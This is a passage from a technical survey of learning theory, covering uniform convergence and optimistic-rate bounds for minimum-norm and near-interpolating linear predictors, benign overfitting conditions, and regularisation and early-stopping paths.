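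Their proof compares two data distributions that lead to the same fitted models. One draws its inputs from a finite list whose length is proportional to $n$. Many inputs then appear exactly once in training, and the interpolator reproduces their noisy labels. When one of these inputs comes up again with a fresh label, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance, so the excess risk is at least a constant. The other distribution has continuous inputs, which never repeat, and overfitting is benign. The minimum-norm solution depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each. Bartlett and Long choose the continuous distribution so that, with a suitably random sample size, these averages have the same distribution in both cases. A bound that depends only on the model cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must be large in both.

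Koehler and colleagues reply that this class of bounds excludes any that use the training error. In Bartlett and Long's construction, the training error distinguishes the two cases. It is positive when inputs come from the finite list, because they repeat with different noisy labels that no model can fit exactly, and zero when inputs are continuous.

### An example with many irrelevant features

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, tested these objections on a regression problem where almost everything can be calculated. The inputs are Gaussian. A fixed number $d_S$ of signal features have variance 1 and determine the label, apart from noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Another $d_J$ features are irrelevant and have variance $\lambda_n/d_J$ each, for a total of $\lambda_n$. First $d_J$ tends to infinity for each $n$, and then $n$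 tends to infinity with $\lambda_n/n\to0$.

The irrelevant parts of different training inputs are almost perpendicular, each with a squared length close to $\lambda_n$. As in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model, they act as a built-in ridge penalty. The signal weights of the minimum-norm interpolator therefore tend to those of ridge regression on the signal features alone, with penalty $\lambda=\lambda_n/n$. The irrelevant weights fit the residuals of that regression and have almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. Since the penalty tends to zero and the number of signal features is fixed, the risk tends to $\sigma^2$, which makes the interpolator consistent and its overfitting benign.

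The minimum-norm interpolator's squared norm is about $\sigma^2n/\lambda_n$, apart from a bounded term. With $n=10{,}000$, five signal features, $\lambda_n=100$, and $\sigma^2=\|\beta^*\|^2=1$, the squared norm is about 101 and the risk is about 1.0006.

A standard Rademacher bound is useless here. The slope of the squared loss depends on the size of the error, so the bound on the gap is four times the product of the complexity and the sum of the largest label and the largest prediction. The complexity is about 1, and the largest of 10,000 labels is usually above 5, so the bound exceeds 20. The bound gets worse as $n$ grows, because larger labels appear.

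A more careful proof could not fix this, because the norm ball contains models whose gap is large. Suppose a model's signal weights are wrong by a vector of squared length 50, perpendicular to $\beta^*$, and its irrelevant weights cancel a tenth of the resulting error on each training example, which adds another 50 to the squared norm. The total is about 101, the same as the interpolator's. The risk is $1+50=51$ and the training error is $1+0.9^2\times50=41.5$, so the gap is 9.5.

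With the best choice of these numbers, the gap grows like $\sigma^2\sqrt{n/\lambda_n}$. Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected two-sided gap over the ball tends to infinity, and they expect the same for the one-sided gap. The construction above confirms the one-sided case, since the risk is larger than the training error.

### The sign-flip argument

No sensible algorithm would produce the model with a gap of 9.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore also consider only the algorithm's typical outputs, as Nagarajan and Kolter did. They prove that any two-sided bound over this set is at least $3\sigma^2$ in the limit. To prove consistency for an interpolator, whose training error is zero, the bound would have to tend to $\sigma^2$.

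The proof takes a dataset and reverses the sign of all its irrelevant features:

1. Gaussian features are symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. If the typical datasets have probability at least $1-\delta$, both are typical with probability at least $1-2\delta$. This is positive when $\delta<1/2$, so at least one such pair exists.
2. Training on the reversed data gives the same signal weights, and irrelevant weights with the opposite sign.
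3. On the original data, the signal weights leave a residual $r_i$ on example $i$. The original model's irrelevant weights contribute $r_i$ and so fit the label exactly. Those of the reversed model contribute $-r_i$, leaving an error of $2r_i$.
4. The residuals are mostly noise, with mean square close to $\sigma^2$. The reversed model's training error on the original data is therefore about $4\sigma^2$, while its risk is about $\sigma^2$.

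The argument works for many consistent interpolators besides the minimum-norm one, including the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. It even works for the interpolator closest to $\beta^*$ in that norm, which no real algorithm could find. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) had proved a similar result for the minimum-norm interpolator with any nonsingular Gaussian covariance, but with $\frac32\sigma^2$ instead of $3\sigma^2$.

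Again, this failure applies only to two-sided bounds. For any consistent algorithm, one can define the typical datasets as those on which its risk is close to $\sigma^2$, and a one-sided bound then holds automatically. But this definition assumes consistency, so the resulting bound cannot be used to prove it.

### Taking the worst case over interpolators only

The bad models in both arguments have large training errors. Zhou and colleagues remove them by studying

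$$\sup\big\{L(\beta):\ \|\beta\|_2\le B,\ \hat L(\beta)=0\big\}.$$

In the example, this supremum has a simple form. Suppose an interpolator's signal weights are wrong by a vector of squared length $a^2$. To compensate for this error on the training data, its irrelevant weights must fit a remainder with mean square $\sigma^2+a^2$, which takes a squared norm of at least about $n(\sigma^2+a^2)/\lambda_n$. If the interpolator has no more norm than necessary, its risk is also about $\sigma^2+a^2$, so the risk is proportional to the squared norm. Compensating for all of the error in the earlier bad model would take a squared norm of about 5,100, which would put the model far outside the ball.

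If $B$ is $\alpha$ times the minimum norm, the worst risk tends to $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. Interpolators with norms up to 10% above the minimum therefore have an asymptotic risk of at most $1.21\sigma^2$, and some of them attain this bound. At twice the minimum norm, the bound is $4\sigma^2$.

The proof by Zhou and colleagues gives a more general formula. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of $v^\top\Sigma v$ over unit vectors with $Xv=0$, which is the largest variance in any direction that the training data leave unconstrained. If the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat\beta$ is consistent, the worst risk is

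$$L(\hat\beta)+\kappa\big(B^2-\|\hat\beta\|^2\big)$$

plus a remainder that vanishes if the second term stays bounded. In the example, $\kappa$ is about $\lambda_n/n$. The formula also shows how much the starting point of gradient descent matters. Descent from $\beta_0$ ends at an interpolator whose squared norm exceeds the minimum by at most $\|\beta_0\|^2$, so a starting point of bounded norm does not affect consistency.

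One can object that this is not uniform convergence, because the set of interpolators depends on the sample, while the usual definition fixes the set in advance. Zhou and colleagues accept that their notion is weaker but reply that it is standard, since Valiant used it in 1984 for learning without noise and textbooks introduce the subject with it. The result can also be stated for a fixed norm ball. With high probability, every model in the ball either has positive training error or obeys the bound. Optimistic rates, which tighten as the training error falls, extend this to the models in the ball with positive training error.

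### The theorem for Gaussian data

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a similar bound holds well beyond their example. Koehler and colleagues proved it for Gaussian inputs with any covariance $\Sigma$, in a linear model with Gaussian noise. With high probability,

$$\sup_{\|\beta\|_2\le B,\ \hat L(\beta)=0}L(\beta)\ \le\ (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n},$$

where $B\ge\|\beta^*\|_2$ and $\gamma$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. The main term is the square of the Rademacher bound for the ball, with a leading constant of exactly 1.

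Their general theorem replaces the ball by any compact set and measures its size by the Gaussian width,

$$W(\mathcal S)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{s\in\mathcal S}|\langle s,H\rangle|,$$

where $H$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. This is similar to Rademacher complexity, but it tests the set against one random direction instead of a training sample. The worst risk over interpolators in $\mathcal K$ is at most about $W(\Sigma^{1/2}\mathcal K)^2/n$. For a ball of radius $B$, the width is at most $B\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$.

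The proof rescales the weight error to $v=\Sigma^{1/2}(\beta-\beta^*)$, so that the risk is $\sigma^2+\|v\|^2$. Interpolation then means $Zv=\xi$, where $Z$ is a matrix of independent standard Gaussians. The Gaussian minimax theorem, due to Gordon, lets us bound the worst case by a simpler problem with two Gaussian vectors $g$ and $H$ in place of $Z$. In that problem the constraint is

$$\big\|g\|v\|-\xi\big\|\le\langle H,v\rangle .$$

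The left side is close to $\sqrt{n(\|v\|^2+\sigma^2)}$, which is $\sqrt n$ times the square root of the risk. Squaring both sides and dividing by $n$ shows that the risk is at most about $\langle H,v\rangle^2/n$, and the Gaussian width limits how large this can be.

If a few directions have much larger variances than the rest, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ overstates the worst risk. Covariance splitting corrects this by dividing the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ into two groups, usually the strong directions and the weak ones. We then write $\Sigma=\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2$, where $\Sigma_1$ contains the strong directions and $\Sigma_2$ the weak ones. The bound becomes

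$$(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ now includes a term of order $\sqrt{\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_1)/n}$ for the strong directions. In the numerical example, the main term is 1.06 with the whole covariance and 1.01 if $\Sigma_1$ contains the five signal features.

The theorem is imprecise at ordinary sample sizes, even though its leading constant is sharp. Koehler and colleagues show that the constant in $\gamma$ is at most 66. With that value and five signal features, the theorem applies only from about 51,000 examples, and reducing $\gamma$ to 0.1 takes about five million. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues expect a similar result to hold more widely.

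### Recovering the conditions for benign overfitting

To apply the bound to the minimum-norm interpolator, one needs to know how large $B$ must be. Koehler and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\|\hat\beta\|_2\le\|\beta^*\|_2+\sqrt{1+\epsilon}\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}} .$$

The error $\epsilon$ is small when $n$ is large and $\Sigma_2$ has many directions of similar variance. The effective rank

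$$R(\Sigma_2)=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_2^2)}$$

measures the number of such directions, and equals $m$ when $\Sigma_2$ has $m$ equal nonzero eigenvalues. Substituting the norm into the risk bound gives

$$L(\hat\beta)\le(1+\gamma)(1+\epsilon)\left(\sigma+\|\beta^*\|_2\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}{n}}\right)^2 .$$

The factors $\sqrt{n/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}$ and $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2/n}$ cancel in the noise term, leaving exactly $\sigma$. This answers Belkin's objection for Gaussian regression, because the interpolator's norm gives the noise level with the right constant.

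The risk therefore tends to the noise floor if some sequence of splits satisfies

$$\frac{\operatorname{rank}\Sigma_1}{n}\to0,\qquad \|\beta^*\|_2\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}{n}}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R(\Sigma_2)}\to0 .$$

The number of strong directions must be small compared with $n$. The weak directions must have a small enough total variance that they barely shrink the signal, and there must be many more than $n$ of them, so that the fitted noise spreads thinly across them. The irrelevant-features example meets all three conditions.

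A power law $\mu_i=i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$ does not meet these conditions. If $\Sigma_1$ contains the first $k$ directions, $R(\Sigma_2)$ is proportional to $k$ (about $3k$ when $\alpha=2$), so $k$ would have to be both much smaller and much larger than $n$. This agrees with the tempered overfitting described in the previous section.

Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler had already found nearly the same conditions by analysing the minimum-norm interpolator directly. Their conditions use $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, but the new ones use $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2$, which is smaller when a few eigenvalues are very large. However, the uniform argument gives a somewhat slower rate in some terms, such as $\sqrt{\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_1)/n}$ instead of $\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_1)/n$. Its main advantage is that it also covers interpolators whose norm is close to the minimum.

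The same method works for other norms. For the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, Koehler and colleagues give what they believe is the first proof of consistency with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. The proof requires the logarithm of the number of features to grow faster than $n$. Even if the logarithm only equalled $n$, 100 examples would require about $10^{43}$ features.

### Bounding a surrogate instead

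Negrea and colleagues keep the usual definition of uniform convergence, with a set fixed in advance, but apply it to a different predictor. For any surrogate $\tilde\beta$,

$$L(\hat\beta)-\hat L(\hat\beta)=\big[L(\hat\beta)-L(\tilde\beta)\big]+\big[L(\tilde\beta)-\hat L(\tilde\beta)\big]+\big[\hat L(\tilde\beta)-\hat L(\hat\beta)\big].$$

Only the middle bracket needs a uniform bound. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the surrogate $\tilde\beta$ is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Nobody could compute it in practice, but it is needed only for the proof.

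The surrogate makes the same training predictions as the true weights $\beta^*$, so its training error is the mean squared noise. The last bracket is therefore about $\sigma^2$. The middle bracket tends to zero uniformly over all possible surrogates under the conditions of Bartlett and co-authors, if $\|\beta^*\|^2\|\Sigma\|$ stays bounded. The remaining term is the extra risk from fitting the noise, and Negrea and colleagues take the bound on it from the earlier direct analysis. They first claimed slightly weaker conditions than Bartlett and co-authors, but Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem uses the same conditions as Bartlett and co-authors.

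This proof shows that uniform convergence can be useful even when it fails for the interpolator itself. However, uniform convergence handles only the part of the model that fits the signal. The hardest step, showing that the fitted noise does little harm, uses other methods. Koehler and colleagues add that the approach does not show that a low norm is the reason for the low risk, or predict the risk of other low-norm interpolators.

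## Uniform bounds for near-interpolators and along the whole path

### Adding the training error to the bound

The bound of Koehler and colleagues covers only models with zero training error. In *Optimistic Rates* (2021), Zhou and colleagues extended it to models with any training error, again for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. Apart from terms that are usually small when $n$ is large, they proved that with high probability every model in a set $\mathcal K$ satisfies

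$$L(\beta)\le\Big(\sqrt{\hat L(\beta)}+C\Big)^2,\qquad C=\frac{W(\Sigma^{1/2}\mathcal K)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The complexity $C$ is the Gaussian width from the previous section divided by $\sqrt n$. For linear models, it equals the Rademacher complexity. The bound holds for balls of every radius at once, so we can use each model's own norm and take $C=\|\beta\|_2\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}$.

Expanding the square bounds the gap between risk and training error by $2C\sqrt{\hat L(\beta)}+C^2$. If $C$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, this bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ in general but of order $1/n$ when the training error is zero. Bounds that tighten as the training error falls are called optimistic rates.

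Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari proved a bound of this form in 2010 for smooth losses and much more general data, but with a hidden factor of $200{,}000\log^3n$, which is about 66 million for 1,000 examples. Such a factor matters little for large $n$ if $C$ tends to zero. But when a model fits noise, $C^2$ can stay close to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ however large $n$ is. Even a factor of 2 would then give a bound of $2\sigma^2$ for an interpolator whose risk tends to $\sigma^2$. Zhou and colleagues reduced the factor to exactly 1.

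The small terms still matter at ordinary sample sizes. With covariance splitting, the complexity uses only the weak directions $\Sigma_2$, and the theorem multiplies the bound by $1+\gamma$, where

$$\gamma=32\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{rank}\Sigma_1}{n}}\right)$$

must be at most 1. With five strong directions and 75% confidence, this requires about 12,000 examples, compared with 51,000 for the earlier theorem.

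### The proof by Gordon's comparison

The proof extends the one for interpolators in the previous section. With the same rescaled weight error $v$ and Gaussian matrix $Z$, the training error satisfies

$$\sqrt{n\hat L(\beta)}=\|Zv-\xi\|=\max_{\|u\|=1}u^\top(Zv-\xi).$$

Gordon's theorem again lets us replace $Z$ by two Gaussian vectors, so that $\|v\|\,g^\top u+H^\top v$ takes the place of $u^\top Zv$. The maximum over $u$ is then

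$$\big\|g\|v\|-\xi\big\|+\langle H,v\rangle .$$

As before, the first term is close to $\sqrt{nL(\beta)}$. The second term can be negative, which is how a model's training error can be lower than its risk. If the second term is never below $-F(\beta)$, then $\sqrt{n\hat L(\beta)}$ is at least about $\sqrt{nL(\beta)}-F(\beta)$. Gordon's theorem transfers this bound to the original problem and at most doubles the probability of failure.

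The variable $\langle H,v\rangle$ has the same distribution as $\langle\beta-\beta^*,x\rangle$ for one fresh input $x$. So $F$ can be any continuous function that, with high probability, is at least $\langle\beta-\beta^*,x\rangle$ for every $\beta$ at once. Then $C=F(\beta)/\sqrt n$. The Gaussian width is one choice of $F$, but not always the best.

Ordinary least squares with $p<n$ shows what a better choice can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, we can take $F(\beta)$ to be about $\sqrt{p\,(L(\beta)-\sigma^2)}$, which gives

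$$\sqrt{L}\le\sqrt{\hat L}+\sqrt{\frac pn\,(L-\sigma^2)} .$$

With half as many features as examples, the least-squares solution has a training error of about $\sigma^2/2$. This model is a near-interpolator, although it is not overparameterised. To leading order, the only risk that satisfies the uniform bound is then $2\sigma^2$, which is the exact limit.

### Why the training error alone gives a slow rate

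For least squares with $p/n$ fixed, the error in the bound of Zhou and colleagues shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, while the risk fluctuates around its limit by only about $n^{-1/2}$. They prove that no argument based on the size of the training error alone can close this gap. For any constant $c>0$, with high probability, some models have training error within $c\sigma^2/\sqrt n$ of the minimum but risk that is higher than that of least squares by at least a constant times $\sigma^2n^{-1/4}$.

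The least-squares solution minimises the training error but not the risk. Moving a small distance $\epsilon$ away from it raises the training error by an amount of order $\epsilon^2$, but can raise the risk by an amount of order $\epsilon$. The minimum training error varies between samples by about $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$, so a bound that uses only its typical size cannot exclude models at a distance of order $n^{-1/4}$.

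Zhou and colleagues suspect that the same limit applies to minimum-norm interpolators if a bound uses only the typical size of their norm. The limit affects only how fast the bound approaches the right value.

### A flat risk along the regularisation path

Under the conditions for benign overfitting from the previous section, Zhou and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{R\ge\|\beta^*\|_2}L(\hat\beta_R)\to\sigma^2$$

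in probability, where $\hat\beta_R$ is the norm-constrained estimator with limit $R$. Every limit above the norm of the true weights therefore works, whether the model fits almost none of the noise or all of it.

To prove this, consider the points on the line between the true weights and the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat\beta$:

$$\beta_\theta=(1-\theta)\beta^*+\theta\hat\beta,\qquad 0\le\theta\le1.$$

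The residuals of $\beta_\theta$ are $(1-\theta)\xi$, so the square root of its training error is about $(1-\theta)\sigma$. Its norm is at most $(1-\theta)\|\beta^*\|+\theta\|\hat\beta\|$. Under the benign conditions, the complexity at norm $\|\beta^*\|$ tends to zero and the complexity at norm $\|\hat\beta\|$ tends to $\sigma$. At the norm limit for $\beta_\theta$, the complexity is thus about $\theta\sigma$. The constrained estimator with this limit fits the data at least as well as $\beta_\theta$, so

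$$\sqrt{L(\hat\beta_R)}\lesssim(1-\theta)\sigma+\theta\sigma=\sigma .$$

As a model fits more noise, its training error falls and its complexity rises by amounts that cancel exactly. The cancellation requires the constant multiplying the complexity to be 1, because a factor of 2 would replace $\sigma$ by $(1+\theta)\sigma$.

At $\theta=0$ the argument no longer uses the interpolator and needs only two of the three conditions. A well-chosen ridge penalty brings the risk close to the noise floor whenever there are few strong directions compared with $n$ and $\|\beta^*\|\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2/n}$ is small. If the third condition also holds, so that there are many more than $n$ weak directions of similar variance, the penalty does not need to be tuned.

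Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 examples and 20 times as many features. One feature had a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 1. The others had a standard deviation of 0.05 and no effect on the label. The noise variance was 0.5. Over ten repetitions, the risk of the ridge solution was roughly flat once the solution's norm exceeded $\|\beta^*\|=1$. The bound followed the risk along the whole path, even though the training error and the norm both changed greatly.

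The limiting formulas for irrelevant features from the previous section give approximate values for this design:

| Ridge penalty | Squared norm | Training error | Risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 3.4 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The last column contains only the leading terms. With its stated constants, the theorem would need about 4,900 examples here, even at 75% confidence.

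### Other losses

The squared loss is not essential to the argument. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, allow any continuous loss $f(\hat y,y)$ of a prediction $\hat y$ and a label $y$. Their bound applies to a smoothed version of the loss, the Moreau envelope

$$f_\lambda(\hat y,y)=\inf_u\big[f(u,y)+\lambda(u-\hat y)^2\big].$$

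For each suitable $\lambda>0$, the risk under $f_\lambda$ is at most the training error under $f$ plus $\lambda C^2$, apart from small terms. For squared loss, $f_\lambda$ is $\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}f$, so the bound becomes

$$L\le\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big)\hat L+(1+\lambda)C^2 .$$

The best choice, $\lambda=\sqrt{\hat L}/C$, recovers $(\sqrt{\hat L}+C)^2$. The squared hinge loss, which penalises classifiers for scores below a fixed margin, has the same property, so the flatness result extends to maximum-margin classification. It also extends to regression where the label is a nonlinear function of a few directions of the input, with the risk of the best linear model replacing $\sigma^2$. For losses that change by at most $G$ per unit change in the prediction, the gap is at most $GC$, half the standard bound from the previous section.

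A simpler condition appears in Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*. If the square root of a non-negative loss changes by at most $\sqrt H$ per unit change in the prediction, then, up to small terms,

$$L\le\big(\sqrt{\hat L}+\sqrt H\,C\big)^2 .$$

The square root of the squared loss is the absolute error, so $H=1$. A short calculation shows that logistic loss satisfies the condition with $H\approx0.10$. The theorem also covers losses with kinks, and the paper applies it to recovering a signal from magnitudes alone and to regression through a single ReLU unit. One version covers a two-layer network whose hidden units share one weight vector and differ only in their thresholds and output weights, with all weights trained jointly.

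### Data that are not Gaussian

All these theorems assume Gaussian inputs, because their proofs rely on Gordon's theorem. The 2022 paper's experiments with other inputs suggest that the bounds often hold more widely, but the 2023 paper shows that they cannot hold for all data with the same covariance. In its counterexample, $x_1$ is a standard Gaussian, $h=1+|x_1|$, the label is $y=h^2$, and every irrelevant feature is a Gaussian variable multiplied by $h$. These features are uncorrelated with $x_1$, but their overall size depends on it.

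Every linear model without an intercept has a risk of at least $\mathbb E h^4\approx19.6$, so the Gaussian bound, which would limit the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator to at most about $(\mathbb E h^2)^2\approx12.9$, does not apply. Fitting errors takes less norm on examples where $h$ is large, so the interpolator effectively minimises a weighted loss. The paper proves a bound for that weighted loss instead.

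Benign overfitting can fail even when the features are independent. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study inputs with independent, light-tailed coordinates. They prove benign overfitting for interpolators with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm for every $p>1$, under conditions that match the known ones for $p=2$. But when the inputs are scaled random signs, the excess risk of the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator grows at least as fast as $\sigma^2\ln n$ with constant probability. The consistency result of Koehler and colleagues for that norm therefore depends on Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir analyse only exact interpolators, so they give no bound along the path.

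### From the regularisation path to early stopping

Zhou and colleagues apply their bound to ridge and the lasso but do not cover early stopping. We can extend it to early stopping using the comparison of norms from the basic inequality.

Suppose gradient flow stops when its training error equals that of the true weights. Its norm is then at most $2\|\beta^*\|$, so up to small terms

$$L(\beta(t))\le\left(\sigma+2\|\beta^*\|\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}{n}}\right)^2 .$$

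This bound tends to the noise floor under the same two conditions as for well-tuned ridge, so the factor of 2 does not change the limit. If $\sigma=1$ and $\|\beta^*\|\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2/n}=0.03$, the bound is 1.12, compared with 1.06 for ridge. For a fixed covariance and fixed true weights, the bound on the excess risk shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, which is slower than the $n^{-2/3}$ that early stopping can achieve when the eigenvalues fall like $i^{-2}$.

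If training continues to a lower error $\tau$, the factor becomes costly. Under the benign conditions, the ridge solution with training error $\tau$ has complexity of at most about $\sigma-\sqrt\tau$. Doubling its norm gives

$$L(\beta(t))\le\big(\sqrt\tau+2(\sigma-\sqrt\tau)\big)^2=(2\sigma-\sqrt\tau)^2 .$$

At $\tau=\sigma^2/4$ this is $2.25\sigma^2$. For squared loss, the exact filters reduce the factor from 2 to 1.2985 but still leave a constant excess. The table shows the bounds in units of $\sigma^2$.

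| Training error | Norm factor 2 | Norm factor 1.2985 | Norm factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.32 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3.16 | 1.52 | 1 |

A general comparison of norms is therefore not enough, but for gradient flow the benign conditions imply a sharper one. Let $X_2$ be the part of the inputs in the weak directions. The mean squared relative difference between the eigenvalues of $X_2X_2^\top$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2$ is $(n+1)/R(\Sigma_2)$, where $R$ is the effective rank, and it tends to zero under the third benign condition. Adding the strong directions disturbs only a vanishing fraction of the $n$ eigenvalues, so nearly all of them are almost equal. The filters of gradient flow and ridge coincide when the eigenvalues are equal.

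When the training error reaches a fixed $\tau<\sigma^2$, gradient flow has fitted nearly all of the signal and the same fraction $f$ of the noise in almost every direction. The square root of the training error is then about $(1-f)\sigma$ and the complexity is about $f\sigma$. These add up to $\sigma$, so the risk tends to the noise floor. The flatness result therefore also holds along the optimisation path for squared loss, at every fixed training error between zero and $\sigma^2$. This completes the 2021 proposal of Koehler and colleagues for linear regression under benign conditions.

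### Does norm growth make these bounds loose?

Power-law eigenvalues do not satisfy the benign conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that norm-based uniform bounds are necessarily loose for such eigenvalues, because the squared norm of a near-interpolator grows at least like $n^\alpha$ with $\alpha>1$. They consider a hypothetical bound of order $B^2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n$ and write that they know of no extension of the interpolator bound to positive training error, although *Optimistic Rates* had already provided one.

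With any fixed kernel, fitting noise requires a larger norm as the sample size $n$ grows, as in the previous section, and a longer training time. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) shows that kernel gradient flow needs a time of order at least $n$ to fit a fixed fraction of the noise. A growing norm can make a bound loose, depending on the factor that multiplies the norm in the bound.

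When $\alpha=2$, $p\gg n$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the ridge solution with a training error of 0.33 has a risk of 1.33 and a squared norm of about $0.034n^2$. Since $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma\approx1.64$, the optimistic rate with the whole trace gives a bound of 64 for 1,000 examples and 583 for 10,000, so Wang and colleagues are right that a bound of this kind diverges.

They also write that the bound from the more refined theorem of Koehler and colleagues grows with $n$, but covariance splitting prevents this growth. If $\Sigma_1$ contains the first $\theta n$ directions, the remaining trace is about $1/(\theta n)$, and the squared complexity is $0.034/\theta$ for every $n$. However, the condition $\gamma\le1$ limits $\theta$ to about $1/1{,}024$. The best bound in the limit of large $n$ is then about 83, which is finite but too large to be useful. For the minimum-norm interpolator, whose risk is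 2, the theorem of Koehler and colleagues gives a bound of about 3,500 in the same way, which is also too large to be useful.

Most of the excess comes from a simplification at the end of the proof. Before that step, the argument of Zhou and colleagues gives, for large $n$,

$$(1-\sqrt\theta)\sqrt L\le\sqrt\tau+\sqrt{\frac{0.034}{\theta}} .$$

Splitting off 11% of $n$ directions now gives a bound of 2.87.

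A different choice of $F$ removes the rest. For any $\kappa>0$, a weighted version of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\langle\beta-\beta^*,x\rangle\le\sqrt{\kappa\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2+L(\beta)-\sigma^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{x_i^2}{\mu_i+\kappa}} ,$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. When $\kappa$ is the effective penalty from the section on high-dimensional limits, the last sum is close to $nI$, where $nI$ is the number of directions that ridge fits. The bound becomes

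$$\sqrt L\le\sqrt\tau+\sqrt{I\,\big(\kappa\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2+L-\sigma^2\big)} .$$

For ridge, the formulas in that section give $\kappa\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2\approx(I-J)L$ and $L-\sigma^2=JL$. The first term on the right of the inequality is $(1-I)\sqrt L$ and the second is then $I\sqrt L$, so the two sides are equal. No other value of $L$ satisfies the inequality at the same norm and training error, so the bound gives the exact risk, 1.33 in the example. This holds for every $\alpha>1$, however fast the norm grows.

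Zhou and colleagues explain why such a sharp choice exists. They replace the Gaussian width of $\mathcal K$ with a local width, which uses only the models in $\mathcal K$ that are at least as close to $\beta^*$, in prediction error, as the model in question. They show that the resulting bound is nearly optimal for the model with the lowest training error in a convex set.

Norm growth therefore does not rule out uniform bounds, as Wang and colleagues note in their discussion of limitations. They call for bounds that depend on the data, but a bound that uses only the norm, the training error and the covariance is already sharp for ridge. Users may still be unable to calculate this bound, because the covariance is usually unknown.

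### Early-stopped near-interpolators under a power law

For early stopping, the weighted bound is very sensitive to the norm. In the same example with $\alpha=2$, a model with a training error of 0.33 and a norm 1% above that of ridge has a bound of 1.43 instead of 1.33. The bound rises to 1.72 when the norm is 10% above that of ridge, and to 3.94 when it is twice that of ridge. Near the minimum, a small relative increase in the norm raises the bound by an amount proportional to the square root of that increase, for the same reason that the training error alone gives a slow rate for least squares.

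The norm of gradient flow can be calculated in this case. Random matrix theory shows that the nonzero eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$, multiplied by $n^2$, have the limiting density

$$\frac{\sqrt{s-\pi^2/16}}{2s^2},\qquad s>\frac{\pi^2}{16}.$$

The training error is the average of $(1-f(s))^2$ over this density, where $f$ is the spectral filter, and the squared norm is $n^2$ times the average of $f(s)^2/s$. For $\alpha=2$, the excess risk is the average of $f(s)^2$. As a check, these formulas give the values above for the ridge filter.

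When gradient flow reaches a training error of 0.33, its norm is 2.0% larger than that of ridge at the same training error. The weighted bound then places its risk between 1.23 and 1.48, and the exact value is 1.39. Ridge does slightly better here. So a uniform bound can give a useful guarantee for an early-stopped near-interpolator even when overfitting is not benign, if we know its norm to within a few per cent.

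No general theorem provides that accuracy. For other smooth convex losses, the best factor that holds in every case is between 1.41 and 2, and they lack the fixed eigen-directions that this calculation relied on. Logistic regression near interpolation therefore still has no sharp guarantee, although its loss satisfies the square-root condition.

A bound that used only the training data, without the norm, would not help. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study linear classifiers on Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the training data have almost the same test error. In their numerical comparison, gradient descent finds a classifier with lower test error than the vast majority, so a bound that covers every classifier fitting the data cannot explain its accuracy.

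## Simulations and neural-network experiments

### Gradient descent and penalties on simulated data

The theorems for general convex losses allow the two paths to be far apart, so simulations are the main evidence on how far apart they usually are. Paik and colleagues compared gradient descent with ridge penalties in linear, logistic and Poisson regression, on datasets of 200 examples with 20 features and 100 examples with 200 features. The features were independent standard Gaussians, the true weights were uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the labels followed the assumed model. For each dataset, they solved 500 penalised problems, with penalties spanning eight orders of magnitude, and ran gradient descent for at least 210,000 steps.

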